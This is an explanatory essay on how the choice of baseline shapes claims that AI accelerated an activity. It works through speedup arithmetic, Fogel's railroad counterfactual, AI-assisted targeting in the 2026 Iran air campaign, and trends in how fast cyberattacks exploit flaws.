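# Choosing historical baselines for claims that AI accelerated an activity

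## What a claim of acceleration compares

An acceleration claim is a statement that an activity goes faster, or produces more in the same time, because of artificial intelligence (AI). People make such claims about writing software, finding drugs, breaking into computer networks, choosing targets for air strikes, publishing research and building AI systems themselves. Some claims rest on a company's own records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. Other claims rest on counts of events, such as targets struck in Iran, and a few rest on experiments.

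Every claim of acceleration is a ratio of the pace of work with AI to a baseline pace. If the work is measured in hours instead, the ratio is inverted, because faster work takes fewer hours. The pace with AI is usually measured, but whoever makes the claim chooses the baseline.

The baseline is the figure, period, trend or group used to represent the work without AI. The counterfactual is what would have happened at the same time and place without the AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so a baseline is only as good as how closely it resembles the counterfactual. The speedup factor is the time that work takes without AI divided by the time the same work takes with it, so 2x means the work takes half the time. "50% less time" and "100% more output per hour" both describe a 2x speedup, though the second sounds like a larger gain.

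Throughput is the number of units completed per period, such as papers per year. Cycle time is how long one unit takes from a stated start to a stated end. One can change without the other. For example, a laboratory that runs ten trials at once instead of five doubles its throughput, but each trial takes as long as before.

Uplift is the gain in performance that access to AI causes, measured against a stated comparison condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people using AI, collects conflicting definitions of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved "uplift studies" for work on how AI might help people do harm. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean the change from one model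 version to the next, so its baseline is an older model, whereas RAND's is a person without AI.

### One job, four speedups

A hypothetical job took 100 hours in 2015 and 60 hours in 2022, before anyone used AI for it. In 2026, it takes 40 hours with AI. The speedup is 2.5x relative to 2015 and 1.5x relative to 2022.

But the job was already getting faster before the AI arrived, with the hours falling by about 7% a year between 2015 and 2022. Four more years at that rate would have brought them to 60 × 0.6^(4/7), or about 45 hours, without AI. Compared with that projection, the speedup in 2026 is about 1.12x. Of the 60 hours saved since 2015, 40 were saved before the AI arrived and roughly 15 more would have been saved if the trend had continued, which leaves about 5 to attribute to the AI.

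Using the trend as the baseline still requires choosing its shape. The 45-hour figure assumes that the hours fall by the same percentage each year. A straight line, which falls by the same 5.7 hours each year, gives 37 hours for 2026, and the job with AI takes longer than that.

| Baseline for 2026 | Hours without AI | Speedup at 40 hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The job in 2015 | 100 | 2.5x |
| The job in 2022 | 60 | 1.5x |
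| Trend, same percentage fall each year | about 45 | about 1.12x |
| Trend, same number of hours off each year | about 37 | about 0.93x |

The straight line would reach zero hours in 2032, which is a good reason to distrust it. But two past measurements are not enough to determine the shape of a curve, and all four rows are calculated correctly from the same three numbers.

### Four kinds of baseline

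The easiest baseline to use is a past period, such as last year or the last year before the AI was introduced. This assumes that nothing else important has changed since, including the staff, the budget, the other tools and the difficulty of the work. That assumption rarely holds for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use AI, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, more heavily. OpenAI adds that its supply of computing power also grew substantially over the same months. A comparison with 2025 therefore cannot separate the effect of Codex from that of the additional computing power.

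Extending a past trend accounts for change that was already under way, but it assumes that the old forces would have kept working at the same rate. If something besides AI sped up after the trend period, the extended line is too low and the comparison overstates AI's effect. If progress would otherwise have slowed, the line is too high and the comparison understates AI's effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the second possibility for AI research, suggesting that more automation may be needed just to keep the current pace.

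A present-day comparison group consists of people, firms or projects that work without the AI over the same period. Events that affect everyone equally, such as a recession or a new funding rule, drop out of the comparison. The comparison still assumes that both groups would have fared alike without AI, but adopters are rarely a fair sample. They may be keener or richer, or they may have reorganised in the same year that they bought the software. Researchers sometimes build a comparison group when they cannot find one. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), a study of paper counts, compares a field's output with a synthetic counterfactual to separate growth specific to that field from movements common to the whole archive. If AI raised output in every field equally, this method would remove that shared rise too, and the estimate would be too low.

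A randomised group without AI comes closest to a counterfactual. Chance decides who gets access, so the groups differ, on average, in nothing else. The comparison relies on assumptions about how the experiment is run. People in the group without AI have to avoid using it, and *Principles and Guidelines* lists unsanctioned use among the main threats, along with spillovers between colleagues and model updates during the experiment. The result applies to one model, one kind of task and one set of people, and extending it to others takes further evidence. "Without AI" must also be defined, since it can mean using pen and paper, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

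Randomisation is the best of these where it is possible. But nobody can randomise a war or the history of an industry, and most large claims about AI are about things on that scale. Those claims have to rest on a past period, a trend or a comparison group instead, and their reliability depends on how badly the assumption behind that baseline fails in the particular case.

### From one stage to the whole

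A sound speedup for one stage of a job can still mislead when a reader takes it for the speedup of the whole. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out the relation for computers, and it holds for any job whose stages follow one another. Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original total time that the stage takes, s is the speedup of that stage, and S is the speedup of the whole.

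Suppose one stage takes up 20 days of a 100-day project, so p is 0.2, and AI makes that stage five times faster. The stage then takes 4 days and the project takes 84, so S is 100/84, or 1.19x. Even if AI did the stage instantly, the project would still take 80 days, so speeding up this stage can't make the whole project more than 1.25x faster. After the fivefold speedup, the stage takes up less than 5% of the remaining time, so speeding it up further would help little. Similarly, OpenAI's staff write code and run experiments faster than before, but the company thinks its overall research progress will probably lag behind those measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

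Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The gain may be far larger than Amdahl's formula gives if it is measured by the size of the problem they can now handle. The results differ because Amdahl's baseline is the old problem, while Gustafson's is the new, larger problem done the old way.

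### Fogel's railroads

The classic case of a changed baseline is a dispute about nineteenth-century freight. Until the 1960s, most economic historians assumed that railroads had been indispensable to American growth. The economist Robert Fogel tested this assumption in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by working out what the country would have used instead, mainly canals, rivers, lakes and wagons.

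Fogel's measure was the "social saving". In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, an early report on the project, Fogel (1962) defined this as actual national income in 1890 minus what income would have been if the economy had adjusted its transport as efficiently as possible to having no interregional railroad. In this counterfactual, Americans still ship their wheat but pay more to do it.

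The economic historian Lance Davis describes how Fogel got the numbers in a review essay on the book. For trade between regions, Fogel took four commodities (wheat, corn, beef and pork) and a sample of 30 out of 825 possible routes between western and eastern cities, and estimated the cost of shipping with and without rail. Fogel added to the water rates the costs that they leave out, such as lost cargoes, extra wagon haulage and the months when canals froze. The saving came to 0.6% of gross national product (GNP). It would have been only 1.3% even if the railroads had carried everything free, because long-distance farm freight was a small part of the economy. This ceiling is much like Amdahl's. For shipments within regions, Fogel estimated the saving from the value of farmland that would have gone out of use without rail. It came to 2.1% of GNP, or about 1% if Americans had built extra canals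 and better roads to make up for the lack of trains.

The 0.6% for trade between regions and the 2.1% for shipments within them add up to the 2.7% that later economists usually quote. Davis restates the book's conclusion as a delay, saying that without railroads the United States would have taken until 31 March 1890 to reach the income per head it actually had on 1 January. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which gave Fogel a share of the 1993 economics prize, put the effect at less than 3% of GNP.

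Some of Fogel's assumptions favoured the railroads. He kept the origins and destinations of shipments fixed, although farmers and merchants would surely have moved some of them, and he assumed that water rates would not have fallen with heavier traffic. Davis also notes that Fogel never solved the optimisation problem meant to pick the cheapest routes, and instead assumed what the solution would be. Critics of the assumption about water transport include the economist Thomas Holmes, whose argument is the subject of the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*.

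The main objection is that Fogel counted only the cost of transport. The 1962 article explicitly treats all other productive resources as fully employed with or without trains. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport may have let other industries grow to a more efficient scale. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates a related effect using county-level census data on manufacturing. In most counties, another dollar spent on labour, materials and capital would have produced more than a dollar of manufacturing output. Railroads gave these counties better access to markets, their businesses expanded, and the country gained more than it saved on freight.

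Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, on top of the 2.7% loss Fogel estimated, which roughly triples the total. This assumes the American population would have stayed the same. If fewer immigrants would have come to a poorer country, the estimated loss rises to 27%. More canals would have made up only a small share of the loss.

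The estimates therefore range from under 3% to 27%, and all of them compare the country with railroads to the country without them. The critics kept that comparison rather than returning to the older practice of crediting railroads with all the growth that followed, but they disputed how much else would have been different without railroads. They have the stronger argument on that point, because a baseline that holds the rest of the economy fixed can make a technology look less important than it was.

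### What depends on the choice

A firm might see the "2.5x" speedup in the invented example and budget for the same AI at a second office. If the job already takes 45 hours there, the firm will get a speedup of only about 1.12x.

Forecasts can also be ratios. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an economic analysis of AI systems that help build their successors, cites an August 2025 exercise in which experts and practised forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. To score that forecast, people must first agree on the rate that is supposed to triple.

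AI companies have written similar ratios into their safety rules. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, with automated research as a plausible cause. The policy is unusually explicit about the baseline, requiring progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Because this progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain, so a ninefold improvement in a normal year would become 81-fold. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because readers could take the earlier text to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached the threshold,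 but with less confidence than before.

The equivalent level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. OpenAI's version is a new model generation in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation or said how to tell when progress is equivalent. These gaps matter because, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

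Legislators have also had to choose a baseline. California SB 53 (2025), which regulates large AI developers, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots), such as a library or the web. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Anthropic's example of a baseline for help with novel chemical and biological weapons is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind measures added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, but when it assesses the risk of a release it also considers what other companies' public models can already do. A new model may look dangerous compared with a world without generative AI but nearly harmless if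 those public models can already do the same things.

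## Choosing the unit and the past case: the pace of air strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and commentators soon credited AI with the speed of the campaign. The available baselines for testing that claim are earlier air campaigns. Less than a week into the war, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, published a comparison. Its *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the two countries were hitting more targets per day than were hit in any other campaign of recent decades.

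### Targets, strikes and munitions

Armed forces publish counts of targets (the things or places they hit), strikes (attacks) and munitions (single bombs or missiles). One strike often uses several munitions, and one target may take several strikes. No standard ratio converts one count into another.

The United States mostly announced targets, more than 2,000 in the first four days. Israel announced 500 targets for the first day and then gave only partial figures, such as 750 targets in Tehran. Airwars assumed that Israel had kept up its first-day rate, which adds another 2,000, for a total of about 4,000 targets in 100 hours, or roughly 1,000 a day. Half of that total is extrapolated from one day. Airwars calls the estimate conservative, and it may be, because *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Israel's first day at over 750 targets.

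Israel's other figures show that the ratio of bombs to strikes is unstable, even for one air force in one war. In the first week, Israel reported about 5,000 bombs and 2,500 strikes, or two bombs per strike. By 13 March, the totals were around 10,000 bombs, according to The Jerusalem Post, and more than 7,600 strikes, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026), or about 1.3 bombs per strike. Within ten days, an estimate of strikes based on the bomb total and the early ratio would have been a third too low.

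The unit can also change when a news outlet reports an analysis. WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran* refers to Airwars' targets as strikes and compares the pace in Iran with the first four days of the Gaza war. Airwars had no figure for those four days, only a total for the first 23.

### Ratios from 0.6 to 60

Airwars' figures give a different ratio for each past campaign. Airwars estimates that the United States and Israel each hit about 500 targets a day in Iran, so a single column can show the ratio for either country alone.

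| Past campaign | Who struck | Targets per day | Ratio, both countries in Iran (1,000 a day) | Ratio, one country (500 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon 2024, first day | Israel | 1,600 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gaza 2023, first 23 days | Israel | 478 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Lebanon 2024, later in the first week | Israel | 280 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Iran 2025, 12 days | Israel | 75 | 13 | 6.7 |
| Yemen 2025, 52 days | United States | about 19 | 52 | 26 |
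| Islamic State 2014–15, first six months | US-led coalition | about 17 | 60 | 30 |

Adding a second air force to the Iran count doubles every ratio. Israel's 500 targets a day in Iran is almost exactly its average in Gaza, so the finding that the Iran campaign ran at twice the pace of Gaza comes from including American strikes in the Iran figure. The combined figure is a fair way to describe how much bombing Iran suffered, but it can't show that AI made anyone faster, because a second air force raises the total even if neither force speeds up.

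The periods don't match either. Airwars compared a four-day rate with averages over periods of 12 days to six months, and air campaigns tend to start fast. Israel's rate in Lebanon fell from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 later that week, and averaged about 200 a day over the two months to the ceasefire. For Gaza, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, NPR, 2023) reported more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. That is about 320 a day, down from 478 over the first 23 days, although a week's truce accounts for part of the drop.

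Matching the periods changes the answer a good deal. By CSIS's figures, the two countries hit about 1,750 targets in Iran on the first day, 1.1 times the 1,600 that Israel hit on its first day in Lebanon. For the United States, whole campaigns can be compared. It had hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran by 6 April, just before the ceasefire, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). That is about 340 a day, or 18 times the rate in Yemen instead of 26.

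The combined rate seems to have lasted beyond the opening days. American officials reported over 15,000 targets by Day 14, again more than 1,000 a day, and CSIS attributes more than half of them to Israel. But Israel's own figure for that date was 7,600 strikes, so the total may well add Israeli strikes to American targets.

A more basic problem is that most of these campaigns began after militaries had started to adopt AI. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, its programme to bring AI into intelligence and targeting, in 2017, and Israel was already using AI to find targets in Gaza in 2023. Only the war on Islamic State began before both. It gives the largest ratio in the table, but it is a very low baseline. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* (2014) counted 167 strikes in the first 43 days of that war, against more than 42,000 in the 43 days of the 1991 Gulf War. The pace had fallen by a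 factor of 250 in 23 years, even though weapons and computers had improved. The enemy in 2014 was small, had few armoured vehicles and stayed close to civilians.

### The air wars of 1991 and 2003

Airwars limits the record to recent decades in its text, but in its subheading it claims more targets than "any previous campaign". Its only figure for 1991 is the 150 separate targets with which the United States opened the war. The more than 1,000 American targets on the first day in Iran are nearly seven times that number, but counting strikes instead of targets gives a very different result.

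The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) counted 41,309 coalition strikes in 43 days, or 961 a day. It counted one strike for each type of target an aircraft attacked on a flight. A jet that dropped four bombs on a munitions factory made one strike, while a jet that dropped one bomb each on a missile site, a bridge, a tank and a cement plant made four. On 95% of flights, the aircraft made one strike. Ten jets bombing the same factory therefore made ten strikes, though a press release in 2026 might count the factory as a single target.

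The first "day" in the 1991 tables has 1,223 strikes, but it lasted 37 hours, which works out to about 790 per 24 hours. The next three days had 811, 660 and 554 strikes. Even in this archive, about a fifth of the records are based on orders for missions, with no report from the unit that flew them, and A-10 squadrons had at first inflated their totals by counting flights back to their main bases.

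The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counts strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by aim point, the exact spot where a weapon is meant to land. A large target such as an airfield has many aim points. In 30 days, coalition aircraft and missiles struck 19,898 aim points (663 a day) with 29,199 munitions (973 a day). The Air Force published no daily series for aim points, so the opening days of 2003 can't be compared with those of 2026.

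| Campaign | Unit | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War 1991, 43 days | Strikes | 961 |
| Iraq 2003, 30 days | Aim points struck | 663 |
| Iraq 2003, 30 days | Munitions | 973 |
| Iran 2026, US and Israel, first four days | Targets | about 1,000 |
| Iran 2026, US alone, about 38 days | Targets | about 340 |

Counts of strikes and aim points would both be higher than a count of targets for the same bombing, so these numbers do not refute the record. But a claim of a "record" 1,000 a day needs to specify the unit, because a coalition without modern AI sustained nearly 1,000 strikes a day for six weeks.

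Munitions are the unit that matches best. Israel dropped about 1,000 a day in the first days in Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer put the American total at over 2,000 in 96 hours, or about 500 a day. Together, the two countries used about one and a half times as many munitions per day as the 2003 coalition averaged over a month, while the United States alone used about half the 2003 average.

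The comparison also depends on the kind of target. More than half of the 1991 strikes and 78% of the 2003 aim points were attacks on ground forces, often in support of an advancing army, and the 2026 campaign had no ground invasion to support. Excluding those attacks, the 1991 coalition made about 300 strikes a day on targets that the researchers could classify, and the 2003 coalition struck about 144 aim points a day. The American average in Iran was higher, at 340 targets a day, even though counting strikes or aim points gives the older wars higher figures than counting targets would. The recent pace was therefore probably exceptional for bombing aimed at targets other than ground forces.

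### Finding targets and hitting them

An air force has to find and approve a target before it can hit it. The two best-known military AI systems, the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel, are used mainly for finding and approving targets. Whether they raise the number of targets hit per day depends on whether strikes are limited by the supply of approved targets or by the capacity to hit them.

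Suppose an air force can hit 500 targets a day, starts the war with a list of 5,000, and finds 100 new ones daily. The list shrinks by 400 a day, so the air force hits 500 a day for twelve and a half days and then drops to 100. If AI doubles the rate of finding targets to 200 a day, the list lasts almost 17 days, and the pace then drops to 200. The two campaigns run at the same pace for the first twelve days. From then until almost day 17, the campaign with AI runs at five times the pace of the other, and after that at twice the pace. Airwars measured the opening days, when this effect is hardest to see.

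The American campaign in Iran roughly followed this course. CSIS notes that in the first 24 hours, US forces worked from a target list that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had kept for years. After Day 10 the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and in the last two weeks it averaged 273. CSIS thinks the pace fell partly because the original list was running out and new targets took time to identify, check and turn into a plan of attack. It also points to aircraft that needed maintenance and crews that needed rest. Still, the fastest day was the one that depended least on finding new targets during the war. AI may have helped to build the original list, but planners had had years to build it.

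In 2003 the coalition had more than enough capacity to find targets. Commanders nominated 30,542 aim points in 30 days, more than 1,000 a day, and over half of the nominations came from the ground forces' headquarters. Planners put 25,240 on the official list, and the coalition struck 19,898. Any of these figures could be reported as "the number of targets". Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force tallies results of coalition air war* reports that aircraft targeted 25,240 aim points, but that is the number on the official list.

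Several other things set the pace of hitting:

- **Aircraft.** The 1991 coalition sent up nearly a thousand on the first day, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank. The 2003 total was 1,801, including tankers and transports.
- **Munitions.** The long-range missiles that US forces fired at first in Iran cost around $3.5 million each and were scarce. Guided bombs cost less than $100,000.
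- **Air defences.** American bombing picked up between Days 7 and 10, once aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop those cheaper bombs.
- **Distance.** Lebanon borders Israel, which makes 1,600 targets in a day far easier there than in Iran.
- **Surveillance.** Israel had watched Gaza densely for years before 2023, as RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from a London defence institute, points out.
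- **Rules on civilian harm.** Islamic State fighters sheltered among civilians because they expected the coalition's rules to hold back its bombers. A government that loosens such rules gets more permissible targets without any new technology.

Targets per day is also a measure of throughput. It doesn't measure cycle time, the time from first sighting to strike. An AI system could cut cycle time sharply while the supply of aircraft and bombs kept the daily total the same.

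### Maven's 20 people and 2,000

The most repeated figure about Maven, that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to flag possible targets, and passes each request along the chain of approval. Drawing on interviews with people involved, Probasco studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps had matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell for urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war.

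This comparison holds performance fixed and counts staff, so it is a claim about labour, not speed. It is also between an exercise and a war.

Probasco's figure of 2,000 people looks too large for the job described. The Air Force's figures for 2003 list 156 missions in 30 days against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other fleeting or important targets, or about 28 a day in all. The air operations centre, which ran the whole air war, had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003. If Probasco's figure is the size of that centre, it includes people who scheduled tankers, managed airspace and wrote the daily orders for some 1,800 aircraft. A cell of 20 does none of that, so the reduction in staff for the same work would be less than a hundredfold.

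Later versions of the claim omit the conditions. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the corps reached its result with 20 soldiers "instead of 2,000". The 2,000 were in a different organisation two decades earlier, but the wording makes the comparison sound like a staff cut.

A related figure has changed even more as it has been repeated. Army leaders said they hoped Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. The headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* turned the decisions into targets per hour. By May 2026 the hope was being reported as an actual rate. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary by two law professors, said Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour in the Iran war. At that rate, 13 hours would have produced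 nearly as many targets as the United States hit in the whole campaign. The figure is probably a garbled version of the army's hope, or of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day.

### Israel's 50 a year and 100 a day

The Israeli multiple is larger. It comes from *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a Ynet interview with Aviv Kochavi, who had recently stepped down as head of Israel's armed forces. Kochavi said that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the May 2021 operation there, he said, a new Targeting Directorate produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase in the rate of producing targets.

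The 50 is a yearly rate that Kochavi did not link to any war, while the 100 is a daily rate during a war, when sensors, analysts and commanders were all focused on Gaza. Kochavi had described a much smaller increase while still in office. JNS, a news agency, reported him telling a military intelligence conference that targets that once took a year to identify now took "a month or two", depending on the front, which is six to twelve times the earlier rate.

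The low baseline is also hard to reconcile with Israel's earlier air campaigns. An investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, found that in those campaigns the air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. At that pace, a year's supply of 50 new targets would have lasted half a day at most. The earlier campaigns must have used targets accumulated over many years or found during the fighting, and the yearly figure for Gaza leaves out at least the latter.

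Kochavi was describing hundreds of officers and soldiers working with AI. He did not name Gospel, though later accounts often attribute the 100 targets a day to that system. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), an Israeli intelligence official similarly credited the target bank to AI together with hundreds of intelligence officers. The baseline for the 730-fold figure is thus a military without the directorate, its staff or its AI, so the figure does not show how much each contributed.

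### The case that AI raised the pace

AI may have sped up air strikes even where the multiples are weak. The best evidence comes from Gaza, where the difficulty of finding targets had limited the pace of strikes. Before October 2023, according to Airwars, air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day, and Israel had been running out of targets at lower rates than that. It then hit 11,000 in 23 days and 22,000 in ten weeks, in a territory it had already bombed repeatedly. Something had increased the supply of targets, and +972's sources credited Gospel.

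Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, described the same bottleneck in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. He recalled that his forces often left a lot of intelligence unused because they had too few analysts to process it, and he favours AI in target selection for that reason. In a sworn declaration reported in the same article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours.

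RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* makes the strongest argument about Iran. AI tools can combine intelligence, recognise and track objects, match weapons to targets, estimate civilian damage and assess results. Several of these tasks belong to the hitting stage, so AI could have raised the pace even while the prepared list lasted. RUSI adds that the United States had never before carried out precision strikes at such a rate, but whether that is true depends on the unit. In 2003 the coalition used 19,948 guided munitions in 30 days, or 665 a day, which is more than the roughly 500 a day in Stanley's statement. RUSI may be right if the unit is distinct targets. However, the 2003 coalition used three munitions for every two aim points. A force that needs only one per target can hit more targets with the same number of bombs, and guidance had been improving since long before Maven.

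The claim that AI caused the fast pace of strikes on Iran rests mostly on inference. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind Maven, declined to discuss the system's performance with Al-Monitor (2026), which nevertheless assumed from the sustained pace that Maven had played a central role. Airwars likewise took the high rate as a sign that AI was feeding the American target lists. A high rate can't be both the evidence that AI was used and the effect that AI is supposed to explain. Stanley's declaration is better evidence of use, but he gave no baseline for the 96 hours. Estimating AI's effect would require figures that neither government has published, such as the number of targets on the list when the war began and the number that analysts added each day with and without the software.

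A confounder specific to Gaza is that the definition of a target may have changed. The Lieber Institute commentary argues that AI widens the range of people and buildings that a military treats as legitimate targets. If so, part of the rise in targets per day comes from counting more people and buildings as targets. The evidence from Gaza still makes it likely that AI raised the pace there, but the size of the increase is unknown, and a figure like 730 is not a reliable estimate of it.

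### Counting hits

A target count rises by one for every target hit, regardless of what the strike achieved. The more than 1,000 targets hit on the first day of American strikes in Iran included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex, and Iran says the attack on the school killed 168 children, as Al-Monitor reported. RUSI attributes the school strike to faulty historical data.

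Operation Igloo White, an earlier attempt to automate the search for targets, shows how far a count can differ from results. From 1968 to 1973 the US Air Force scattered acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Computers at a base in Thailand processed the signals, and controllers sent aircraft to bomb the convoys. The Air Force measured its success in trucks destroyed or damaged, though crews bombing at night through jungle could seldom check what they had hit. In 1971 Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff reported that the truck kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. New trucks from the Soviet Union and China could explain some of the gap, since a year's losses can exceed the stock at any one time. But supplies kept coming down the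 trail, and in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam had enough in the South, including tanks, to launch its largest offensive of the war up to that point.

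## Trends that began before AI: the speed of cyberattacks

Security companies were publishing yearly figures on the speed of cyberattacks well before ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore estimate how fast attackers would be today if they had kept improving at the old rate, which nobody can do for air strikes. Several of the best-known figures show that attacks have become much faster, and many people credit AI.

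### Extending a trend past a start date

The usual method is called an interrupted time series. Analysts measure the same thing at regular intervals before and after an event, fit a line to the earlier measurements and extend it. They take the gap between the extended line and the later measurements as the effect of the event. In its common form, the model is

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + e

where Y is the measurement at time t, T is the start date, and D is 0 before the start date and 1 from then on. The old trend, a + bt, serves as the counterfactual. The term c is a sudden jump at the start date, d is a change in slope after it, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The estimated effect at time t is c + d(t − T).

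Extending the earlier trend line assumes that whatever drove the trend would have continued unchanged. Whoever collected the data must also have kept the same definitions and kinds of case throughout. Analysts need to choose the start date before looking at the data, because anyone who searches a fluctuating series for a break will usually find one.

A placebo test checks how easily the method produces false effects. The analyst picks a false start date from years when the real cause could not have acted, and uses only data from before the real start date. The method should show no gap. If it shows one anyway, a gap of similar size at the real date is weak evidence of a real effect.

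### Mandiant's time to exploit

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins. Its "time to exploit" is the average number of days from the release of a patch for a software flaw to the first known attack using that flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the usually quoted values of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. The 63 days covers 2018 and 2019 together. Mandiant's earlier analyses, which Information Security Buzz summarised in 2024, put the mean at 44 days by early 2021, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023.

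OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 2023 is the earliest sensible start date for an effect of capable language models. Of the total fall of 70 days, 31 came before 2023 and another 27 came during it, so more than four-fifths of the fall was over by the end of that year. Models of that period were poor at building exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which even the models available just before April 2026 could rarely build the most serious kind.

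The three values from before 2023 are enough to extend the trend roughly. The table compares the later values with a straight line that falls by about 10 days a year and a curve that falls by 20% a year.

| Year | Mean time to exploit (days) | Straight line | Gap | Same percentage each year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 23 | −18 |
| 2024 | −1 | 5 | −6 | 18 | −19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 | −5 | −2 | 14 | −21 |

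By 2025, the gap between the data and the earlier trend is 2 days if the trend is drawn as a straight line and 21 days if it is drawn as a percentage curve. The curve is an odd choice here because it can never go below zero, while the measure does. With either shape, most of the largest gap is already present in 2023. After that, the gap shrinks on the straight line and widens by only about 4 days on the curve. If AI were the cause, the gap should have grown quickly as the models improved.

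We can run a placebo test by pretending that AI arrived in 2021 and using only the values of 63 and 44. A straight line through them gives 25 days for 2021–22, but the actual figure was 32. By this method, an event that never happened appears to have slowed attackers down by a week. On the straight line, the gaps for 2024 and 2025 are smaller than that. Six values are far too few for a formal fit, but they show that the quoted fall from 63 to −7 does not measure AI's effect.

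Mandiant's count of zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, is a more striking example of an increase that preceded ChatGPT. Mandiant identified 80 in 2021, two and a half times the previous record of 32, set in 2019. If ChatGPT had come out in January 2021, many people would have blamed it for the increase. Mandiant suggested that growth in cloud services, phones, connected devices and the market for exploits had contributed.

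### A mean below zero

A mean of −7 days means that the first known attacks came, on average, a week before the patch. Because this figure measures timing relative to the patch rather than speed, dividing 63 by −7 doesn't give a meaningful speedup factor. The figure falls when attackers start earlier, but also when vendors take longer to write patches or investigators get better at tracing an attack back to its beginning.

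Attacks before a patch was available were already normal before AI. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, found that attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available. The median time from patch to exploitation was therefore already negative. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a widely sourced chart of this measure, describes the recent negative values as medians without accounting for the earlier negative median.

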